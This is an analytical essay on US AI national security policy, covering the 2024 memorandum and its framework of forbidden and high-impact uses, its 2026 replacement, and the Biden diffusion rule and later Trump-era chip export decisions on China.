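The memorandum came with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which applied to AI in national security systems. FedScoop described the framework as a counterpart to the rules that already governed other federal uses of AI.

The framework forbids nine kinds of use. Agencies may not use AI to track people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They may not use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight. They also may not remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

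A second category, "high-impact" uses, is allowed with safeguards. An agency that wants software to label travellers as suspected terrorists, for example, first has to write down the expected benefits and possible failures, and it should drop the project if the benefits don't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It then has to check the quality of the data, test the system in realistic conditions, look for unlawful discrimination, train the operators and make particular people accountable for decisions. Where feasible, someone who did not help develop the system has to evaluate it. After deployment, the agency has to keep monitoring the system.

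Sullivan argued that such rules would speed up adoption. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, so officials who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slower to try it. He compared this to the early railways, where safety standards let trains run faster. This is plausible because a commander can plan around a tool with a known error rate but has to guess about an untested one. But the tests and paperwork also take time, and the framework allowed for this. According to the copy in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year, renewably, if it would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Whether the rules sped up adoption overall depended on which had been holding agencies back, doubts about the technology or the approval process. Sullivan offered no evidence on this beyond the railway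 analogy.

The civil-liberties concern was that the government would use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, risks that Stars and Stripes (2024) mentioned in its report on the memorandum. The framework's wording did not rule out either use. Some of the bans only forbade agencies to do "unlawfully" what the law already prohibited. The ban on tracking applied only if the person's exercise of rights was the sole reason, so an agency that could give a second reason could still track them. The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon directive. It also let agencies police themselves, since no court or outside body had to approve a waiver and the framework gave nobody a right to sue.

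The administration answered that there would be oversight within the government and some disclosure. The chief AI officer had to consult the agency's civil-liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials before granting a waiver, and report it to the national security adviser within three days of granting it. Departments had to publish the number of waivers every year. The White House also promised to update the framework regularly, MeriTalk reported. These measures would have made it harder for an agency to ignore the rules quietly, but they gave little help to the people affected. Agencies had to tell their own employees when AI had contributed to an adverse employment decision, but had no similar duty towards a traveller whom the software wrongly labelled a terrorist.

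### What happened to the memorandum

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum, which left the Trump administration to carry out nearly all the orders that had deadlines. Only two deadlines fell before Biden left, for setting up the group on buying AI and a group to coordinate the agencies' AI policies. The reviews of visas and intelligence priorities were due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump's inauguration.

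Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day. Soon afterwards, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), he ordered officials to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI models. But he left NSM-25 formally in force for more than sixteen months. The agencies' progress reports were to go to the president, not the public, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of the memorandum's orders the agencies carried out.

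It is clearer what happened to a few parts of the memorandum. Biden had followed up the section on data centres with an executive order on 14 January 2025, which cited NSM-25 (Federal Register, 2025). In July, Trump revoked that order and issued his own measures for faster permits and financial support in the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The Commerce Department kept the AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

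On 5 June 2026 Trump cancelled the memorandum itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was written to carry out NSM-25, so this wording almost certainly covers it too. The new orders deal with many of the same subjects:

| Subject | Biden, October 2024 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
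| Skilled people | Faster visas for foreign experts | Special hiring and pay, and a reserve of outside experts |
| Computing power | Faster permits for data centres and power plants | A plan for secure computing for the security agencies |
| Intelligence | Priority for threats to American AI companies | Priority for studying foreign AI |
| AI secrets | Review of foreign investments; warnings to companies | Help for companies with security and staff vetting |
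| Testing | Voluntary tests by the AI Safety Institute; classified tests by other agencies | Standard methods from the military and intelligence agencies |
| Limits on use | Nine forbidden uses; safeguards for high-impact ones | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| Other countries | Shared norms for AI | Sharing findings about foreign threats with allies |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. The complaint about burdens conflicts with Sullivan's railway argument, though the fact sheet offers no more evidence than he did. The complaint about suppliers does not fit the text of NSM-25, which told agencies to ensure access to a wide range of AI systems from competing companies.

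Trump was concerned about suppliers because of a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nguyen and Horowitz recount in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. Trump's memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change a model they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of one of its leading AI companies. The question is serious for a policy of staying ahead, because companies like Anthropic held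 the lead that Sullivan described in 2024.

Observers disagree about how much changed under Trump. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" in the policy for the security agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed, and *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes the loss of safeguards. Horowitz is right about the goal. Sullivan had also demanded speed, and Trump promised a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries, which is at least as ambitious as Biden's goal of the largest possible lead. EPIC has the better case on safeguards. Trump's published text keeps human accountability as a principle but drops the list of forbidden uses, including the one about nuclear weapons.

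Detailed rules may restore some of these limits. Trump gave officials until 3 September 2026 to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, and to revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Washington Examiner commentary *Trump's AI mandate*, published the week of that deadline, still treated the weapons directive as unfinished.

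## The January 2025 rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the broadest of his administration's export rules, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025, 90 FR 4544), usually known as the diffusion rule. It required a licence to send AI chips to any country, capped how many most countries could import, and restricted the export of some AI models. Exporters had until 15 May to comply but never had to, because the Trump administration announced that month that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

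### What the earlier rules had missed

After October 2023, Chinese companies needed an American licence to import an H100, even for a data centre abroad, but they could still use one. According to Sam Winter-Levy's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, officials worried that Chinese organisations were renting restricted chips from foreign cloud companies, or using shell companies to set up data centres in countries that could still import the chips.

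Malaysia shows how large the rental business could become. Using data from SemiAnalysis, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* forecast that the country's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was to lease 628 of those megawatts. If all of that powered H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling, ByteDance could use about 450,000 chips without importing any.

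Since 2023, BIS had required licences to export AI chips to the Middle East, and it used them to bargain with the United Arab Emirates. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, wanted Nvidia's chips and got them after agreeing to sell its holdings in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The administration was pleased with the deal, but it had taken months, and officials did not want to repeat the process for every company and country.

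Officials also worried about where the largest clusters would be. Cloud companies build where electricity is cheap, permits are quick and governments offer money, and the Gulf states could offer all three. Even if no chip there ever reached a Chinese user, the machines that trained the most powerful models might end up in countries whose governments the United States could not rely on. Winter-Levy reports that officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of those machines.

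### Eighteen allies, and caps for most of the world

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) kept the 2023 definition of a restricted AI chip but extended the licence requirement to every country. The bureau expanded its foreign direct product rule to match, so a chip made in Taiwan with American tools needed a licence to go to Brazil. The bureau exempted some buyers and set different terms for others.

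Eighteen allies could import AI chips freely: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The exemption depended on where the buyer was headquartered as well as where it was located, so an Indian company's data centre in Germany did not qualify. Qualifying buyers had to sign a one-time statement promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission.

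Almost nothing changed for China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under an American arms embargo, and BIS still presumed that it would refuse a licence.

That left about 150 countries (Brookings, 2025), including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Poland, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. BIS would normally approve sales to each country until the chips licensed since the start of 2025 reached a total TPP of 790 million. After that it would refuse. The cap covered 2025 through 2027 and did not count chips a country already had. BIS could raise a country's cap by up to 100% if its government gave Washington assurances about security.

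The cap of 790 million TPP allowed about 50,000 H100s, each with a TPP of 15,832. Small orders did not count towards the cap or need a licence. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP of chips in this way each calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS counted these orders by the ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

| Limit | Total TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
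|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Approved national operator, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 | 119,000 |
| Approved national operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 141,000 |

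The caps allow a fixed amount of computing power, so a country subject to them falls behind American companies, which can keep buying. CSIS describes the caps as shrinking over time because they allow fewer chips of each new generation, but 22,000 B200s can do as much arithmetic as 50,000 H100s. The fixed limit on chips for China had worked in the same way since 2022. BIS was now applying the method to friendly countries too, and promised to review the numbers after 2027.

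### Approved operators

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", meaning a data-centre operator that BIS had vetted in advance. An approved company's chips did not count against any country's cap. BIS offered two versions of this status.

**Universal** status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 allies. It let a company such as Microsoft or Google build data centres almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries without applying for a licence each time. In return, the company could put no more than 25% of its AI computing power in capped countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American company with the equivalent of 2 million H100s would have had to keep at least a million in the United States. It could have put up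 to 500,000 in capped countries, with no more than 140,000 in any one of them, such as India.

**National** status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries. An Emirati company could get it for data centres in the Emirates but would have to apply again to build in Kenya. The company's quota rose each quarter until it reached 320,000 H100s in 2027, more than six times the ordinary cap for a whole country.

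Operators of both kinds had to accept security rules modelled on those for the US government's sensitive but unclassified data. Server rooms could have no windows. Operators needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system that would bring someone within 15 minutes. They had to screen their staff for past work with Chinese military or intelligence bodies, guard against the seizure of their chips, report their stock of chips to BIS twice a year and admit inspectors. They also had to show that they did not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced Chinese networking equipment. The most expensive measures were not due until January 2026.

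An operator also could not let anyone use the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance, and it could not serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies of an embargoed country. A national operator had to give BIS a list of its customers.

### The control on model weights

A company could avoid the chip controls by training a model in the United States and sending the weights abroad. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights secret, if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 300 times what GPT-3 took, and Winter-Levy notes that no existing model had reached that threshold. BIS would normally refuse a licence if the recipient's headquarters were outside the United States and the 18 allies. The control also covered models trained abroad on American-designed chips.

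An American developer could still serve customers everywhere. For example, it could store its weights in its own secure data centre in India and let Indian companies use the model over the internet, but it could not give them the weights. BIS did not restrict models that a developer had published for anyone to download, since requiring a licence would not undo their release. The threshold would also rise as published models improved, so that the control never covered a closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best public one.

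The caps on chips alone could not have prevented such training. Running at full speed on 16-bit numbers, 50,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three weeks, or about two months at a more realistic 40% of full speed. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could have trained a model at the threshold. BIS therefore also barred approved operators from training such models without permission in capped countries or for customers from those countries.

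### A buyer in Warsaw

Before the rule, a Polish-owned cloud company, for example, could have bought any number of H100s without the US government's permission. Under the rule, its options depended on how many it wanted.

For 1,500 chips, the buyer would have signed a statement about their use and taken delivery, and the seller would have notified BIS. The buyer could have placed a similar order each year.

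An order for 20,000 chips would have needed a licence, and the application had to include a purchase order. The licence would generally have lasted a year. The order would have used up two-fifths of Poland's cap. If a government laboratory and a few banks had already taken 35,000 chips, only 15,000 would have been left until the end of 2027, unless the Polish government negotiated a higher cap.

To get 150,000 chips, the company would have had to become a national operator, replace any advanced Chinese networking equipment and rebuild its security. Poland would also have needed an arrangement with the United States. Even then, the company would have had to wait until 2026 for some of the chips, because its quota would not have reached 150,000 before then.

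The Polish company could also have rented chips from an American company with universal status. The chips would have been in Warsaw if the American company had room under its 7% limit for Poland, and otherwise in Frankfurt. Renting would have been the quickest way to get computing power, but the Polish company would have remained a customer. CSIS expected many data-centre owners to end up relying on American companies. Owners borrow heavily to build, and a building without chips earns nothing while the loan payments fall due, so an owner waiting for approval would be tempted to lease the space to an American cloud company that was already approved.

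### The case for the rule

Raimondo said the rule would "help build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*. BIS argued in the Federal Register that advanced models could help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected the models to greatly benefit medicine and education if trustworthy organisations ran them securely. It cited the 2018 export control statute, in which Congress declared that national security requires American leadership in technology.

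The first of the rule's three more specific aims was to keep chips from China. If a country can import any number of chips, it has a surplus that smugglers can draw on, and inspectors cannot track every chip. Caps reduce that surplus and shift the largest purchases to operators who must account for every chip. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) supported the rule mainly for this reason, warning that any delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries.

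The rule did much less to restrict the renting of chips. BIS barred approved operators from training models above 10²⁶ operations for Chinese customers, and from serving China's army and intelligence services. Otherwise, Chinese companies could still rent the chips. No model had passed the threshold, so ByteDance could have gone on using a Malaysian data centre to train models comparable to the best of the day and run them for its users. BIS said it would restrict renting chips to run models only if it did the same for data centres in the United States. The caps would have limited how many chips were available to rent, but this was an indirect way to address renting, which officials had named as a main reason for the rule.

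The rule was better suited to keeping the largest clusters in the United States and allied countries. According to the SemiAnalysis data, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and together with the 18 allies it had more than three-quarters. The limits of 50% and 25% would have held American companies to roughly that distribution while they expanded. Anthropic pointed out that American firms had first developed solar panels and lithium-ion batteries but Chinese firms now made most of them, and it feared the same would happen with AI data centres. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, because it competes with Chinese developers and needs many chips itself.

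The rule's remaining aim was to trade access to chips for security. G42 had agreed to give up Chinese equipment to get Nvidia's chips, and the rule offered similar terms to everyone in writing. The trade was attractive as long as nobody else could supply comparable chips, so officials saw reason to make it while the American advantage was large.

### Objections from the companies

Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and said it would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". This was misleading, because BIS included an exception that let sellers ship without a licence gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centres to every country except the embargoed ones. But Nvidia did stand to lose sales of its data-centre chips, and its broader argument, that America wins by selling its technology to the world, deserves a proper answer.

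Oracle, the software and cloud company, made that argument at length. In December, Ken Glueck (2024), an executive vice president, attacked a draft of the rule in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, predicting that it would cede most of the world's advanced AI to China. The next month, in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) wrote that the draft would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%. That figure is hard to believe. If more than three-quarters of AI data-centre capacity was in the United States and the 18 allies, the capped countries made up less than a quarter of the market, and the rule still let them buy chips.

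Oracle also had a particular reason to object. It had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7% limit.

The prediction about China depended on whether Chinese firms had chips to sell. Officials had discussed this for a year and concluded they did not. Winter-Levy reports that Huawei did not appear to have built a single data centre abroad with its own advanced AI chips, and that China was still smuggling and stockpiling foreign ones for use at home. Chinese firms that could not meet demand at home were unlikely to take over the market in 150 other countries. SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would have produced 1.8 million of its two main AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would have 14.3 million AI chips, most of them much faster, in the United States alone.

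This reply works for the years the caps cover but gets weaker with time. A government planning a data centre for 2030 has to guess what Huawei will sell by then and whether Washington will raise the cap. CSIS warned that instead of accepting the terms or turning to China, capped countries might design their own simpler chips, good enough for most uses and free of American control. They might also build on open models, which the rule exempted and many of which came from Chinese developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model a week after the rule came out. In February, Glueck (2025) argued in *America Last* that customers cut off from American technology would use models like R1 on Chinese cloud services.

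Both sides were guessing how buyers would behave over many years, and the rule was withdrawn before anyone could find out who was right. The companies were probably wrong that China would immediately supply the chips that American firms could not sell. The administration had no good answer for what would happen once Chinese factories caught up, except to say that its leverage was greatest at the time.

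Glueck also calculated that a company using its full 7% in each country would reach the 25% limit after three and a half countries (25 ÷ 7 = 3.57), leaving nothing for the other 140. The arithmetic is correct, but the situation is unlikely, since few countries could use so many chips, and a company could instead put 1% in each of 25 countries. He also objected that a company could export more chips by installing more in the United States, even for games. He reasoned that if 50,000 chips in some country are dangerous, they are just as dangerous after their owner builds another data centre in Texas. He is right if the aim is to keep chips from China. The percentages make sense only for the other aim, which is to keep most of the computing power in the United States.

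### Objections from the capped countries

Many of the capped countries were friends of the United States. They included 19 members of NATO and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. The rule also divided the EU's single market, because a company would have needed American permission to move its chips from Berlin to Warsaw. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the capped countries included Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, and Glueck noted that Israel was now in the same category as Yemen. According to him, Poland and Switzerland had been among 20 favoured countries in the draft but were dropped from that group in the final version.

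CSIS inferred that the administration had chosen countries whose export controls and enforcement resembled America's. This is a sensible test for a rule about smuggling, since a loyal ally can still have weak customs inspections. But the rule's text listed the 18 countries without setting any conditions for joining them, so an excluded country such as Poland could not have learned from it what to fix. CSIS recommended publishing such conditions.

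The administration's defenders also replied that the caps would constrain few countries. Winter-Levy wrote that the rule mainly affected the handful with the ambition and means to build very large data centres. Some capped countries gained, because buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia had needed a licence for any AI chip since 2023 and could now import up to 1,700 H100s a year without one.

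However, the rule considerably affected countries with plans for large data centres. Mukesh Ambani, India's richest man, had announced a 3-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat, and a Brazilian company had proposed a 4.75-gigawatt one. CSIS thought the rule would cause offence beyond its effect on such projects, because forbidding a country to compete is very different from telling it that it was never going to win. The Diplomat (2025) described the result as a "two-tiered world order" in which a few countries dominate the rest, and predicted that the rule would backfire.

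This seems to me the most damaging objection, and the administration could have reduced it by admitting Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states to the favoured group. That would have loosened the controls only slightly, since these countries had few large data centres planned. CNAS, which had supported export controls from the beginning, still endorsed the rule's security goals, but CNAS (2025) acknowledged "substantial concern among international partners" about its complexity.

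### Objections to the timing

Glueck also complained that BIS had issued a final rule days before a change of government without consulting the industry. He wanted BIS to withdraw it, publish a proposal and spend 90 days discussing the proposal. BIS had used an "interim final rule", which is binding once issued and open to comment only afterwards. It had already addressed part of this complaint by giving companies 120 days to comply, which also gave the new administration time to change the terms.

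The delay gave buyers in countries that had never needed a licence four months to stock up on chips. That is hard to reconcile with BIS's refusal to phase in the 2022 rule.

The late date did more harm to the diplomacy. Higher caps and national operators depended on agreements between governments that would take years to negotiate, and few governments would negotiate seriously with officials who had a week left in office. The administration had some reason to hope that its successors would continue the work. The House committee on competition with China had urged it to go ahead, as had Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, and CSIS thought Trump was more likely than not to keep and expand the rule.

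### Whether most of the world fits in a small yard

The diffusion rule barely enlarged the "yard", if that means the list of restricted goods. BIS restricted the same data-centre chips as before and added the weights of models that nobody had yet built. Laptops, phones, gaming cards and ordinary servers stayed off the list. The rule was also milder than the "strategy of control" that the Carnegie Endowment (2024) had described a month earlier, under which only a small group of allies would get the most advanced technology. Under the rule, a company in a country subject to a cap could still get hundreds of thousands of chips if it accepted the conditions.

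For model weights, BIS brought back a version of the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected for chips. The limit on weights was to rise as public models improved.

But Sullivan had also promised to leave ordinary trade alone. Under the diffusion rule, a Portuguese company needed American permission for a large order of chips, and an American company had to calculate what share of its computers it could keep in Brazil. Neither company was an adversary, and the rule applied whether or not anyone suspected them of helping one. CSIS called the small yard a "polite fiction" that had turned into a "global regulatory ordinance", which is a fair description of the rule's effect on ordinary trade.

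The expansion followed from the goal Sullivan set in 2022, because by 2025 China might get chips through nearly any country. CSIS understood the rule as also intended to keep the capped countries themselves at least a generation behind the most advanced models. Sullivan sought the lead because of the threat from China, which does not explain why a capped country such as Portugal should be kept a generation behind.

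The rule still left most chip rental by Chinese companies unrestricted. Congress later took up the Remote Access Security Act, which *How we win* (Glueck, 2026) opposed with the same warning that the United States would end up in second place.

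## What the Trump administration dropped, kept and restored, 2025–2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters were due to comply with the diffusion rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged relations with other countries, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Nvidia, Oracle and some of the capped countries had made similar objections since January. BIS promised a replacement but took eighteen months to issue one.

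The administration still meant to use export controls, and on the same day BIS warned companies that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could break American law. But without caps, officials returned to negotiating with one government at a time, which Biden's team had found slow. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips to each of two companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each order was larger than the ordinary three-year cap that the diffusion rule would have set for the buyer's whole country.

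### From banning the H20 to licensing the H200

The administration was at first stricter than Biden towards China itself. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the company needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip Nvidia had designed to fit just under the 2023 limits. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. It therefore restricted fast memory, the H20's main attraction, which the published test did not measure. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20s it could not sell elsewhere.

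In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the sales were part of a trade deal under which China would supply rare-earth magnets. China had restricted these in April in response to Trump's tariffs. The restrictions were its strongest form of economic pressure, and they won it a concession on chips, which it had never obtained under Biden. In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia pay the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

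Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about alleged security flaws in the chip. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the ban was imposed, but only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the limit of 4,800 that Biden set in 2022.

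BIS put the decision into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The H200 is under both limits, and Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, is over both. The text in the Federal Register attaches several conditions to a licence:

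- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sales may not take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a better kind for American users.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that prohibited organisations can't use the chips remotely.

If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could have bought 500,000. That is ten times the computing power that the diffusion rule would ordinarily have let Portugal import over three years.

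The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration collects its 25% as an import duty. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia has to bring them to the United States for testing before they go to China. The duty is charged under a tariff that Trump introduced alongside the rule, with the same performance thresholds.

In late February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the US government had licensed the sale of small quantities of H200 chips to China. Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports.

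### A rule in force that nobody enforced

BIS had announced the end of the diffusion rule in a press release, but a press release does not repeal a regulation, so the rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. On 12 May 2026, GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. An agency has to send a new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before the rule can take effect, and BIS had not done so. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect.

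In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) expected the decision to have little practical impact because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything. They were right about the caps, which BIS continued to ignore. But the uncertainty mattered a good deal for a different requirement, which the diffusion rule had moved to another part of the code.

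Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply AI chips to a company whose ultimate parent was in China, even if the company itself was in Singapore. In January 2025 BIS moved the part of this requirement that covered the most powerful chips into the section containing the new worldwide licence. Four months later it stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, and exporters asked whether it had also stopped enforcing the older requirement for those chips. The requirement for weaker chips was not in doubt, because it had stayed in its original section.

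On 29 May 2026, an anonymous memo entitled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in Washington. Its author alleged that Chinese companies no longer faced any restriction on buying the most advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that it was still enforcing the 2023 license requirement. BIS reasoned that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule did not affect this requirement because the requirement was older than the rule.

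Officials disagreed about whether there had been a gap. Some worried that companies such as Alibaba had been able to buy servers with Blackwell chips legally through subsidiaries outside China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*). Lawyers interviewed for *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that the pause in enforcement was narrower than some in the industry may have assumed.

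BIS has the better legal argument, since the licence requirement was never removed from the code and the 2025 announcement concerned the diffusion rule's new obligations. But the requirement doesn't keep many chips out of Chinese hands if exporters believe it is suspended. BIS seems to have suspected that some exporters had shipped chips without licences, because it ended the guidance by pointing to the procedure for self-reporting violations. It also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had.

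Nobody has published a reliable count of these purchases. Tom's Hardware repeated an estimate of "hundreds of thousands" that the South China Morning Post had obtained from a single source. The figure refers to chips in the headline but to servers in the article, and a server often holds eight chips.

### The return to a relative lead

In 2022 Sullivan rejected the practice of letting China buy technology that was a couple of generations old. Trump's officials defended their chip sales to China by describing a very similar practice. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that the United States would not sell China its best chips, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best". He was content for China to have the fourth best, the H20.

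Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, applied the same reasoning in November 2025, when he said that the United States might sell Blackwell chips to China in a year or two, when Nvidia would have several better ones. When Trump announced the H200 sales, he stressed that American customers were already moving to Blackwell and would soon have its successor, Rubin, and that neither was part of the deal.

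The H200 decision was at first more generous, measured in generations of Nvidia designs, than the practice Sullivan had abandoned. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, one behind the B200, while a two-generation rule would have limited China to the A100 until Rubin arrived. Biden's limit had allowed China chips with up to 13% of the B200's total processing performance (TPP), unless the government agreed to an exception. The H200 has 44%, and the new threshold allows up to 58%.

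The January 2026 rule only partly restored the sliding scale, because it has no formula for raising the threshold of 21,000. But the older limits on computer speed had no such formula either, and Bessent's remark suggests that this administration expected to raise its threshold from time to time, as earlier presidents had.

### Keeping China dependent

Lutnick also said the United States should sell chips to China so that Chinese developers would become "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, made this argument more fully.

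They argued that China would have AI chips whatever the United States did, so the choice was between American and Chinese chips. Like critics of Biden's first chip restrictions in 2022, they said that if Nvidia left, Huawei would gain its Chinese customers and the programmers who wrote for CUDA. They added that Huawei could later sell to the rest of the world. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% since the beginning of Biden's term, and called the controls a failure. Sacks argued that it made no sense to hand Huawei the whole market when Nvidia could win a large part of it with a less capable chip.

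Sullivan answered this argument after Trump announced the H200 sales. He said that China's main problem in AI was a shortage of advanced computing power, and that Trump was solving it for them.

The disagreement depends largely on whether demand or production limited Huawei's sales. Suppose Huawei can make a million chips a year and Chinese companies want three million. If Nvidia sells them a million of equal quality, Huawei still sells everything it makes, and China gets two million chips instead of one million. But if Chinese companies want only a million and a half, and prefer Nvidia's, the same sales leave Huawei with orders for only half a million chips and halve its revenue.

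In 2025, the first case was closer to the truth. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory was limiting Huawei's production, and Chinese companies were leasing data centres in Malaysia on a scale that suggests they could not get enough chips at home. Under those conditions, H200 sales mostly add computing power, as Sullivan said. The software argument still applies during a shortage, since a programmer who gets an H200 will write for CUDA even if Huawei has sold out. It also concerns a later period, when Huawei can make as many chips as it likes.

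The larger problem for Huang and Sacks was that the Chinese government understood the plan, which Lutnick had described on television. Sacks said in December 2025 that China was turning down the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. Beijing's caution is some evidence that dependence on Nvidia was real and that Chinese officials feared it. But because Beijing can limit imports, it can let in enough American chips to relieve a shortage and still reserve customers for Huawei. The policy would then strengthen China's AI industry without creating much of the dependence that was meant to justify it.

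### The rule of November 2026

BIS issued the replacement for the diffusion rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It mainly addressed Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, a practice that Biden's officials had worried about since 2023 but largely left alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The words "Super Intelligence" in the announcement's title come from an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"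 in official documents.

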